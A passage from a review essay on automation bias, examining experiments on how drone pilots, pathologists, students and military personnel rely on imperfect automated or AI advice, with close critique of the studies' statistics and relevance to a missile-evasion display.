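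Pilots followed this guidance in 359 of 365 cases, or 98 per cent. In five of the other six they climbed or descended instead of turning, and in one the pilot preferred to turn the other way. Pilots complied at the same rate with the wedge and the arrow, and the severity of losses of well clear did not differ significantly between the two.

### A wider range of pilots

NASA had tested mostly experienced drone pilots at a single type of control station. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know whether bands would also help other pilots on other equipment. Williams and colleagues recruited 16 pilots with drone experience and 16 without, and divided them between two very different control stations. Each pilot flew eight short encounters with each of four displays, and the group completed 1,008 encounters in total.

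| Display | Losses of well clear per eight encounters |
|---|---|
| Baseline: traffic and alerts | 2.59 |
| Baseline plus the predicted closest point of approach | 2.39 |
| Baseline plus yellow bands | 1.97 |
| Baseline plus shaded areas to avoid on the map | 1.59 |

The rates are far higher than NASA's, partly because the FAA made the encounters difficult. The screen showed no other traffic until an alert sounded, and in 224 encounters the first alert was already the most urgent. Two-thirds of these encounters ended in a loss of well clear, compared with 14 per cent when the first alert was the one designed to leave time for a manoeuvre. Williams and colleagues also counted every loss instead of excluding those that were not the pilot's fault.

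The benefit of the bands was smaller here and less certain. The study reports p = 0.04 for the improvement over the baseline, but this matches a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.08. The shaded areas did clearly better than the baseline, though not significantly better than the bands. Williams and colleagues suggest that the areas also showed how urgent a manoeuvre was.

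The closest-point display showed something like a predicted miss distance, but only for the course the aircraft was already on. Pilots could see that the other aircraft would come too close, and roughly on which side, but had to work out for themselves which turn would prevent it. The display did not help them significantly. Much of the value of a prediction seems to come from applying it to other possible courses, as the ring does.

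After each set of encounters, the pilots estimated how many times they had lost well clear. Their estimates totalled 169, but the true number was 269. With the bands, they estimated an average of 1.25 losses out of eight, but had 1.97. The bands turned green after a loss to mark the quickest way back to safety, so the display had shown these pilots when they failed. Some may have taken the green as reassurance, but the study did not test this. People who miss a third of their failures will find it hard to judge how far to rely on a display.

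### Bands or a finished route

Bands show what would happen in the near future, but a series of safe choices does not always make a good plan. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared the bands of ACAS Xu with a system that proposes a complete route around the other aircraft. The study came from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and Uppsala University.

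Nine professional drone pilots watched videos of two encounters with each system. In the ACAS Xu videos, a simulated pilot turned to the nearest edge of the yellow band and turned back towards the original course whenever the band receded. Each turn back made the band reappear. In one encounter, the drone zigzagged until it passed in front of the other aircraft. In the other encounter, it never crossed the other aircraft's path and ended up flying alongside it.

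The route system proposed an early right turn behind the other aircraft, then a straight course to the destination. Several participants said they would have done the same with the bands, by turning through the yellow area to the far side. The bands allowed this, but someone looking for the nearest safe heading would not have found it. An operator who followed the ring from one green segment to the next could also miss such a route, because each colour assumes that the aircraft will complete that manoeuvre.

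Eight of the nine participants preferred the route, and one had no preference. The group also rated the route, which was the more directive system, higher for trust and competence. But they did not have a noticeably better grasp of the situation with it. When they had to pick the diagram that matched what the two aircraft had done, they were right 81 per cent of the time with the route and 78 per cent with the bands, which is not a significant difference.

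That extra trust may have been justified, since the route system did better in both encounters. But the finding is based on very few people, who watched the aircraft without controlling it. NLR had developed the route software itself, and Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that the bands might do better in other encounters. The route system also depends on both aircraft sharing their intended routes, which an attacker will not do.

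### What 98 per cent compliance means

The experiments provide good evidence that bands help pilots when the predictions behind them are sound, but little evidence about over-trust, because none was designed to give pilots wrong bands. The FAA's encounters included no false alarms. Every one would have led to a loss of well clear if the pilot did nothing, and pilots learned this. In the questionnaire, 18 of 30 said that the mildest alert meant a loss was coming, although its official meaning was that no manoeuvre was needed.

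The 98 per cent in the experiment by Monk and Roberts is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose that pilots follow correct guidance with probability a and wrong guidance with probability b, and that a share w of the guidance is wrong. Then

compliance = (1 − w) × a + w × b

If w is zero, compliance depends only on a and cannot be used to estimate b. A pilot who checked every recommendation and one who checked none could both have reached 98 per cent. Even if 1 per cent of the guidance had been wrong, following all of the wrong guidance instead of rejecting it would have raised total compliance by only one percentage point. To measure over-trust, researchers have to count responses to wrong guidance separately, as experiments on faulty aids in other tasks have done.

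The pilots also had good reasons to comply. The guidance was usually reliable, they had been trained to follow it, and they had only seconds to act with the other aircraft already too close.

Two accidental faults in the experiment by Mueller and colleagues come closer to a test of over-trust. When two aircraft were already moving apart, the software treated their miss distance as infinite and gave no alert, even if they were still too close. All of the losses of separation attributed to pilots using Omni Bands happened in this situation, although other parts of the display showed that the aircraft would be very close together. This looks like an omission error, but there were only a few cases, and the researchers did not report what the pilots were looking at.

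Stratway+ may have wrongly shown some headings as clear. In two encounters, pilots turned back to their route too early and lost well clear. Mueller and colleagues think the software may have calculated the bands for an aircraft that handled differently from the simulated one. If so, the pilots trusted an incorrect display, which would be a commission error.

*A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a test with 16 military drone pilots. The pilots usually complied with the first directive advisory, but much less often when the software then changed the recommended heading, even though it had already entered the new heading and they only had to click "Send". Smith and colleagues, who interviewed the same pilots, report that the pilots saw the updates as redundant because the aircraft was often already turning. Most pilots also opposed letting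 the software carry out its advisories by itself, because they wanted to be able to prevent an undesirable manoeuvre.

Smith (2023) tested a related system for helicopters and found that pilots most often departed from its advisories when it told them to descend and they judged that they were too close to the ground. In those cases, they could check the advice against what they independently knew about their height.

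### From traffic to missiles

The detect-and-avoid tests differ from missile evasion in ways that affect how much trust is warranted. In the tests, the other aircraft is not trying to hit anyone. Its pilot usually holds a steady course and follows the same right-of-way rules, so a straight-line projection works well. The bands help less when that projection is wrong. Mueller and colleagues' pilots got less than 10 seconds' warning in 60 encounters, mostly because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late, and 36 of these ended in a loss of well clear. A missile changes course throughout its flight to follow its target, and the people who fired it may hide the launch or deceive the sensors that the display depends on.

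A drone pilot can also roughly check a band, because the same screen shows the other aircraft's position, altitude and direction, and a band on the wrong side would look odd. The ring is harder to check because the operator cannot follow how the networks reach their estimates, and the screen does not show the missiles' positions. Even with ACAS Xu, many NLR participants found it hard to understand how the bands would get the aircraft safely past the other one, though they mostly found the bands clearly displayed.

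Detect-and-avoid equipment must also meet published standards. The standards body RTCA issued minimum performance requirements in 2017, and the FAA adopted them for approving equipment the same year. These requirements limit how the system may behave, which gives a pilot some basis for relying on it. Scukins and colleagues give no comparable limit on the error of the ring's predictions.

Finally, the well-clear rule leaves a large margin for error. Only 30 per cent of the losses of well clear in Mueller and colleagues' experiment brought the aircraft within both 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, and none became a near mid-air collision. A pilot who follows a band that is wrong by 100 metres will probably still pass more than a kilometre from the other aircraft, whereas the same error in the ring can turn a missile's predicted 100-metre miss into a hit.

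## How operators come to rely on an aid that is wrong

Even a careful operator can miss a wrong colour. Suppose the F-16's operator has used the ring in a dozen exercises, and it seemed right every time. In the first few, the operator checked the colours against the launch positions on the map. This took several seconds and never changed the decision, so the operator stopped checking and used the time for the mission. In the thirteenth engagement, the missile is a new type and the ring wrongly shows south as green. The operator doesn't see the intelligence note about the new missile because it is in a corner of the screen they no longer look at.

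In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain over-reliance on automated aids mainly through attention. An aid that is nearly always right gives people a good reason to stop watching the raw data. Because its errors are rare, looking away usually does no harm, and each time it seems a little safer. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did a tracking task and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

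Operators may also follow a wrong aid after looking at the data. In some of the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, people followed a wrong diagnosis after calling up the readings that contradicted it, apparently without taking them in. An operator could likewise glance at the intelligence note and go straight back to the green segment.

### How trust grows

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, start from trust instead of attention. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to use it, or distrust it but use it because nothing better is available.

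According to Lee and See, operators can base their trust in an aid on its past performance, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowledge of what it was designed to do. An operator new to the ring has seen little of its performance and may never understand much of how it works, since neural networks are hard to follow. That leaves the ring's purpose as the main early basis for trust. In one experiment that Lee and See review, a written description of the automation's purpose gave operators a high level of trust before they had seen much of it working. A briefing that introduces the ring as a tool for surviving missile attacks could do the same.

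Experience then changes trust gradually. Lee and See report that a simple equation, in which trust moves towards recent performance at a limited rate, fits the way it falls after faults and recovers afterwards. A version for separate forecasts is

new trust = old trust + k × (result − old trust)

where the result is 1 if the forecast seemed right and 0 if it seemed wrong. With k set at 0.1 for illustration, an operator who starts at 0.5 reaches 0.94 after 20 apparent successes. One apparent failure lowers this to 0.85, and ten more successes restore it. Real people often react more strongly to failures than this, but the equation shows why trust built up against familiar missiles would still be high when the first unfamiliar one arrives.

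People judge an aid by the errors they notice. Lee and See point out that operators may check a highly trusted aid less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. If an aid is wrong 6 times in 100 and the operator checks one forecast in five, the operator will find about one error in every 100 forecasts on average, and the aid will seem 99 per cent reliable. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

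Trust is more likely to stay calibrated if it is what Lee and See call *specific*, meaning that it varies with differences between an aid's functions or with moment-to-moment changes in its ability. An operator with specific trust might rely on the ring for long-range launches but doubt it for close ones.

### When following the aid is right

Relying on an imperfect aid is often the best decision. If an operator working alone would choose the right direction 80 per cent of the time and the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator does better by following the aid than by ignoring it. An operator who always follows it will still be wrong 5 per cent of the time, through bad luck rather than bias.

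The harder decision is whether to check. Let r be the chance that the aid is right, d the chance that a check catches an error, and f the chance that a check makes the operator reject good advice. If L is the loss from flying in a wrong direction and c is what the check costs in time and attention, checking is worthwhile when

(1 − r) × d × L − r × f × L > c

This assumes that an operator who catches an error then finds a safe direction, and that one who rejects good advice ends up in a bad one. Suppose L is 100, c is 3, d is 0.8 and f is 0.02. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the left side is 4 − 1.9 = 2.1, which is less than c, so the operator does better not to check. If the aid is right only 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the missile is new, the left side is 32 − 1.2 = 30.8, which is far more than c, and failing to check is a serious mistake.

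This habit is therefore sensible in some engagements and dangerous in others. An experiment can show that people over-trust an aid only if it gives them evidence against the aid that they could have used with a reasonable amount of time and effort.

### Eighty students and a faulty aid

The flight-task experiment in Skitka's report to NASA meets that condition. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published it as an article in 1999. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. For half of them, an aid announced each event and gave instructions for responding to it. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

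Eight flights of about eight minutes each included 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive for another six.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | Not applicable |
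| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, so giving it to them was a good idea if every error was equally serious. But someone who always followed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right. The students, who had perfect gauges as well as the aid, averaged less than one event more than that.

Whether the aid helped overall also depends on how serious each error is. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the twelve events where it failed. If errors on those twelve had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as errors on the ordinary events, the aid would have done more harm than good. In missile evasion, following one wrong green indication could easily do more harm than many small detours.

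Individuals varied a lot. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong directives, and only one person followed none.

Two results fit the usual explanations less well. First, if the aid had freed attention for other work, the students who had it should have tracked the target better than those who did not, but there was no significant difference. Both groups also found the tasks equally difficult. The aid clearly drew attention away from the gauges, but the experiment does not show where that attention went. Second, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so high trust, or at least high stated trust, does not seem to be necessary for over-reliance.

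The participants were students earning course credit, and nothing bad happened to them when they were wrong.

### Describing the situation or recommending an action

Other experiments tested whether the form of an aid's advice affects how much harm the advice does when it is wrong. A *status display* describes the situation, while a *recommendation* or *command display* shows what to do about it.

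Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people an imperfect aid for identifying aircraft. Some saw status information, some a recommendation and some both. The type of information made little difference when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance suffered least among those who saw only status information.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the same comparison with 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can call for opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

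The experiment closest to a choice among coloured segments is by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Eighteen people in a simulated command post had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information. The other three gave advice, as a ranked list of all the options, a short list or a single best choice. Each aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. At 80 per cent, errors by any of the three advising aids reduced people's accuracy more than errors by the aid that organised information. At 60 per cent, all four aids reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

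This is evidence against the idea that showing every option protects the operator. The ranked list showed all the options, as the ring does, but when it was wrong it still caused more errors than plain information did. The result also suggests that a better aid can do more harm when it fails, presumably because people have stopped expecting it to fail.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) analysed 18 experiments. More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less clearly, lower workload, but also with worse performance when the automation failed and poorer situation awareness. The harm was most likely to appear once an aid moved from analysing information to selecting an action. However, the analysis combined significance levels rather than effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the harm increases at that point.

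The trade-off may not appear everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find it among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work, where trained crews have many sources of information and more time.

### Where the ring sits

The ring is very close to the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues found between analysing information and selecting an action. A predicted miss distance is analysis, but each prediction belongs to an action the operator could take, and the colour marks that action as good or bad.

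How strongly the ring recommends an action also depends on how many segments are green. When only one is green, the operator has so little choice that the ring is practically a command, and this happens more often with a stricter colour scale. The ring may therefore cause the most over-reliance when only one direction looks safe, which is also when the operator most needs that direction to be right.

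A display that shows only status would not necessarily be safer. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, pilots could use the location of the ice to work out a response they had learned, but an operator cannot work out eight miss distances from three launch positions. If the software has assumed the wrong missile, a status display that names the missile will also be wrong. A ring that is sometimes wrong should therefore be compared with an unaided guess, which may be wrong more often.

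Green and red also involve different kinds of trust. Lee and See describe Joachim Meyer's distinction between automation that indicates that all is well and automation that signals a hazard. Operators *rely* on the first kind by doing nothing until the indication disappears, and *comply* with the second by acting on the signal. Meyer found that people were more cautious about signals of a hazard. If this holds for the ring, operators will question a red segment on their present course more readily than a green one.

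A false green is a more dangerous error than a false alarm, and *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) gives some support for this concern. Controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, and did significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. An aid that missed conflicts tended to hurt their performance more than one that raised false alarms, but the difference was only marginally significant.

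### Pathologists under a ten-second clock

Most of the classic experiments used simulated aids with errors that the researchers had scripted. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI model with real errors. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the model's predictions in view. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

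With the model's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also scored each estimate as right or wrong by whether it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements, or 7 per cent, an expert who had been right at first switched to a wrong estimate when the model was also wrong. In 29, an expert who had been wrong at first switched to a right estimate when the model was also right.

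The model improved the numbers on average, but among these switches it was associated with more harm than help at the threshold. The same could happen with the ring. A prediction that brings operators closer to the true miss distance in most cases can still push them to the wrong side of the line between orange and green.

Some of the 38 switches may not have been caused by the model. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who said 24 per cent one day might say 27 two weeks later without any advice. To separate this variation from automation bias, the study would have needed a group that repeated the task without the model.

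### Time pressure

Experts made a harmful switch in 19 of 280 judgements with the time limit and in the same number without it. Their errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference could easily be due to chance.

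The study offers better evidence that, across all the judgements, the experts relied on the advice slightly more under the time limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.48 without the limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

Earlier studies differ on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study that found more reliance and a 2022 study that found less. Both results make sense. A person in a hurry has less time to check the advice, but reading and using it also takes time, and someone with a quick answer of their own may not bother. Time pressure would probably make operators rely on the ring more, because they can read its colour in a moment but cannot work out a miss distance, whereas the pathologists could see the cells for themselves.

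### Experience

More experienced pathologists relied on the model less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each level on a four-level scale of experience, from under five years to over fifteen, so it was about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least. Only two of the 28 pathologists had less than five years' experience, so the estimate for that group is uncertain. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the model a little less.

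By contrast, Lee and See describe a 1996 study by Victor Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. The two findings need not conflict, because pathologists with long careers had mostly practised judging tissue by eye, while the pilots had spent their careers working with automation that was usually reliable. An experienced ring operator might have learned from flying to judge which turns are survivable, but be less inclined to use that judgement after years with dependable cockpit systems.

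Personality questionnaires do not reliably identify the operators at risk. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53 per cent of its failures and those who scored low detected 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what an aid can do, but say this needs testing.

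### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking people how much they trust the aid is the easiest way to look for over-trust, but their ratings are not enough to identify it. A high rating is not a problem if the aid is reliable enough to justify it. People can also rely too much on an aid they rate only modestly, as Skitka's students did. And a single rating cannot show whether an operator trusts the ring less against new missiles than against familiar ones.

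Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. In 20 of these, the participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then change their mind. This makes it possible to see what the advice did. Four of the possible outcomes are the most informative:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
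|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person took good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected good advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer for a wrong one |

From these, researchers calculate two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in the first two rows where the person took the good advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in the last two rows where they rejected the bad advice. Someone who always follows the aid scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A person who can tell good advice from bad scores close to 1 on both.

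An older approach counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person had already made the same mistake and the advice changed nothing. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure of over-reliance, since it can rise simply because the aid is good.

Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7 per cent in the pathology study by dividing the 38 harmful switches by all 560 aided judgements, but a harmful switch was possible only if the expert had first been right and the model was wrong. If there were, say, 90 such cases, the experts would have given up a right answer in 42 per cent of them, and their relative self-reliance would be 0.58. The 42 per cent would measure how vulnerable the experts were when a harmful switch was possible, whereas the 7 per cent measures how often such switches happened with this model and these images.

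For estimates on a scale, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An operator who expects a miss of 1 kilometre, sees the ring predict 3 and settles on 2 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice from others. The pathologists averaged 0.51 on a modified version of this measure, which ignores whether they moved towards the advice or away from it. An expert who went from 40 per cent to 20 when the model's estimate was 60 would score 0.33, despite moving away from the advice. Some of the apparent reliance could therefore be ordinary inconsistency between the two rounds.

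Asking operators for an answer before they see the ring is unrealistic, because they would normally see the colours before forming an opinion. Committing to a direction first might also reduce over-reliance. A fairer test would give the same simulated attack to two separate groups, with south wrongly shown in green to one and no colours shown to the other. If 70 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second turned south, the false green would account for the difference of 45 percentage points. A third group with correct colours would show what the ring adds when it works.

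Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices and seven used simulated AI systems. Researchers have improved the measures faster than they have widened the range of people they test.

### Freezing the simulation

Operators who know different things about a situation can make the same choice. One may turn south after weighing up three missiles, and another because south was green on the display. To measure what each operator knew, researchers can use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed in the 1980s for simulated air combat. They stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the participants what was happening. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

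For the ring, the questions should cover Endsley's three levels separately. An operator could be asked how many missiles are in the air, which one is the most dangerous, and how a turn to the west would end. Someone who had only watched the colours might answer the last question well but fail the other two, and a combined score could make that person look reasonably well informed.

What the operator remembers has to be compared with the true situation, not the display. If the ring wrongly shows west as green and the operator remembers west as safe, they have read the ring correctly but misunderstood the danger. Freezes that occur only when the ring is right would not detect this failure.

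SAGAT depends on memory, which can be unfair to someone who knows where to find a fact but doesn't keep it in mind. An alternative leaves the screens on and measures how quickly people answer. This suits an operator who uses several displays, but the questions may prompt them to look at something they would otherwise neglect.

All these tests have difficulty measuring how operators respond to rare errors. The first time an aid fails, the participant may have no reason to expect it. Once they notice, they are likely to check more, so later failures don't show how they respond to an unexpected one. A realistic test would therefore show each person many correct forecasts and a single wrong one, but a small study of this kind would give imprecise results. If 10 out of 20 operators followed the wrong forecast, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 28 to 72 per cent. Researchers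 usually include more failures per person, as Skitka did with twelve in 100 events. This gives more precise results, but about an aid that its users already know to be unreliable.

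## Experiments with military personnel and AI advice

Much of the evidence on over-reliance comes from students, pathologists and pilots using older kinds of automation. Recent experiments gave military personnel advice that supposedly came from AI, and found less over-reliance than the older research suggests. But most of these experiments were about whether to attack someone or whether an aircraft was an enemy, while the ring's operator is trying to avoid a hit.

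### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had to check the wings and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer, in which some features were partly or fully hidden.

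In most rounds, participants then received a message with the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The message described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes made after both good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on AI, not how often they were wrong to do so.

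In May 2025, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice and switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

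Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The fairer comparison uses only the rounds with wrong advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the study's estimated rates for those rounds are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, so the cadets still did about twice as well.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this probably overstates algorithm aversion. The figure is meant to cover advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). They therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it were counted as rejecting correct advice.

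If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice and the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, at 77 per cent, the cadets were already right in about 200 of the rounds with correct advice. These rounds could account for most of the 229 rejections counted in the study.

The results are also difficult to interpret because the questions had only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time. The advice was therefore no better than a guess, and the best policy was to ignore it. Someone who simply disliked changing their mind would have done very well. The cadets also switched less often than the public when the adviser was human, which suggests that part of their advantage came from a general reluctance to switch.

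The cadets had good reason to trust their own answers, since the public got only 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing. But the cadets' advantage remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task does not seem to explain all of it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their model gives little support to the suggestion about AI exposure, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* overstates the evidence, because the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

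The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the message described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability, which is sensible only if such claims are true. An operator who hears that the ring has passed extensive tests might likewise trust it against a missile that the tests never included.

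### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare*, the largest of the military experiments, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. Its researchers built a close replica of an AI system that helps choose targets and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

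Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. Giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they would notice a bad recommendation. The experiments compared two sources of advice, and people can trust one source less than the other but still trust both too much. Suppose 80 per cent of participants approved a strike on an officer's advice and 70 per cent approved it on the AI's. If the strike was a mistake, most of those who saw the AI's advice still approved it.

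Participants may have preferred human advice because they thought the AI was less reliable than an intelligence officer. If they were right, their preference was justified caution rather than algorithm aversion.

Early reports said that Israeli operators had only seconds to check each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, individual operators' attitudes to AI may have mattered less than the commanders' rules.

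### Shoot or hold fire

In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy took part in a simulation that came closer to a real-time display. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe it in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared, aiming and firing with a mouse as if controlling a gun 500 metres away. The right decision was to shoot if the person showed hostile intent with a rifle or handgun, and to hold fire if the person had a camera or phone.

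Some clips had text labels like those produced by object-recognition software. Others had wrong labels or none. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees. The labels still made no significant difference.

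| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper gives these figures for only one of its two sets of clips, but they average exactly to its overall results, so they probably cover both.)

The experiment had so few trainees that it could have missed a modest effect. Treating each decision as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −5 to 11 percentage points for the benefit of a correct label over a wrong one in clear footage.

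Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. They had been warned that there would be mistakes, and Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, think this may have led some of them to ignore the labels altogether. Their other explanation is that people prefer to rely on their own eyes, especially when the stakes are high.

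That preference sometimes led to errors. One set of clips included an oddly shaped camera. According to the paper's model, trainees who saw clear footage of a person in military clothing made the right decision 94 per cent of the time if the person had a rifle, but only 32 per cent if the person had the camera, so they usually shot that person. These shootings are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the trainees hesitated to shoot. Both estimates are for clips with wrong labels. Correct labels did not significantly improve the results, although they could have prevented many of these errors if the trainees had followed them.

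The trainees were confident even when they were wrong, so they could not have relied on their confidence to decide when to look at the label. An operator who ignored the ring and flew by instinct might be just as confident when making a bad turn.

### More plans than a crew can check

The US Air Force has tested AI advice with working operators in a series of events called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* describes the three events of 2025. The first focused on identifying what operators could do about a target or other unit, the second on matching weapons to targets, and the third on planning a course of action. Six industry teams and one military team built software for the third event, and the operators included American, Canadian and British personnel.

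According to Nellis Air Force Base, the software in the third event produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. This compares the best system with typical human performance, but a gap that large would probably remain in a fairer comparison.

With figures like these, a crew would be right to follow the software most of the time. Over-trust would depend on how the crew treated the other 3 per cent of plans, but the DASH figures measure only the quality of the plans.

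The volume of advice makes checking harder. The Department of War reported that in the second event, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A crew could not examine over 100 solutions a minute from each system. The software was about as accurate as people overall, but in one case only 70 per cent of its recommendations were valid. The ring's operator doesn't face this problem of volume because the ring has only eight segments.

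Errors in a plan can also be hard to spot. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind DASH, as saying the team saw no "hallucinations" (plausible but false output) in the third event. It contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning software made subtle errors. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasted one official's measured view of the second event with the enthusiastic press release.

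Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported faster decisions and better human-machine teaming in a related experiment in July 2026. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, covered another DASH event in September.

### Two older military displays

Two older experiments are closer to the ring in some ways, because they tested displays for urgent decisions, and they reached different conclusions.

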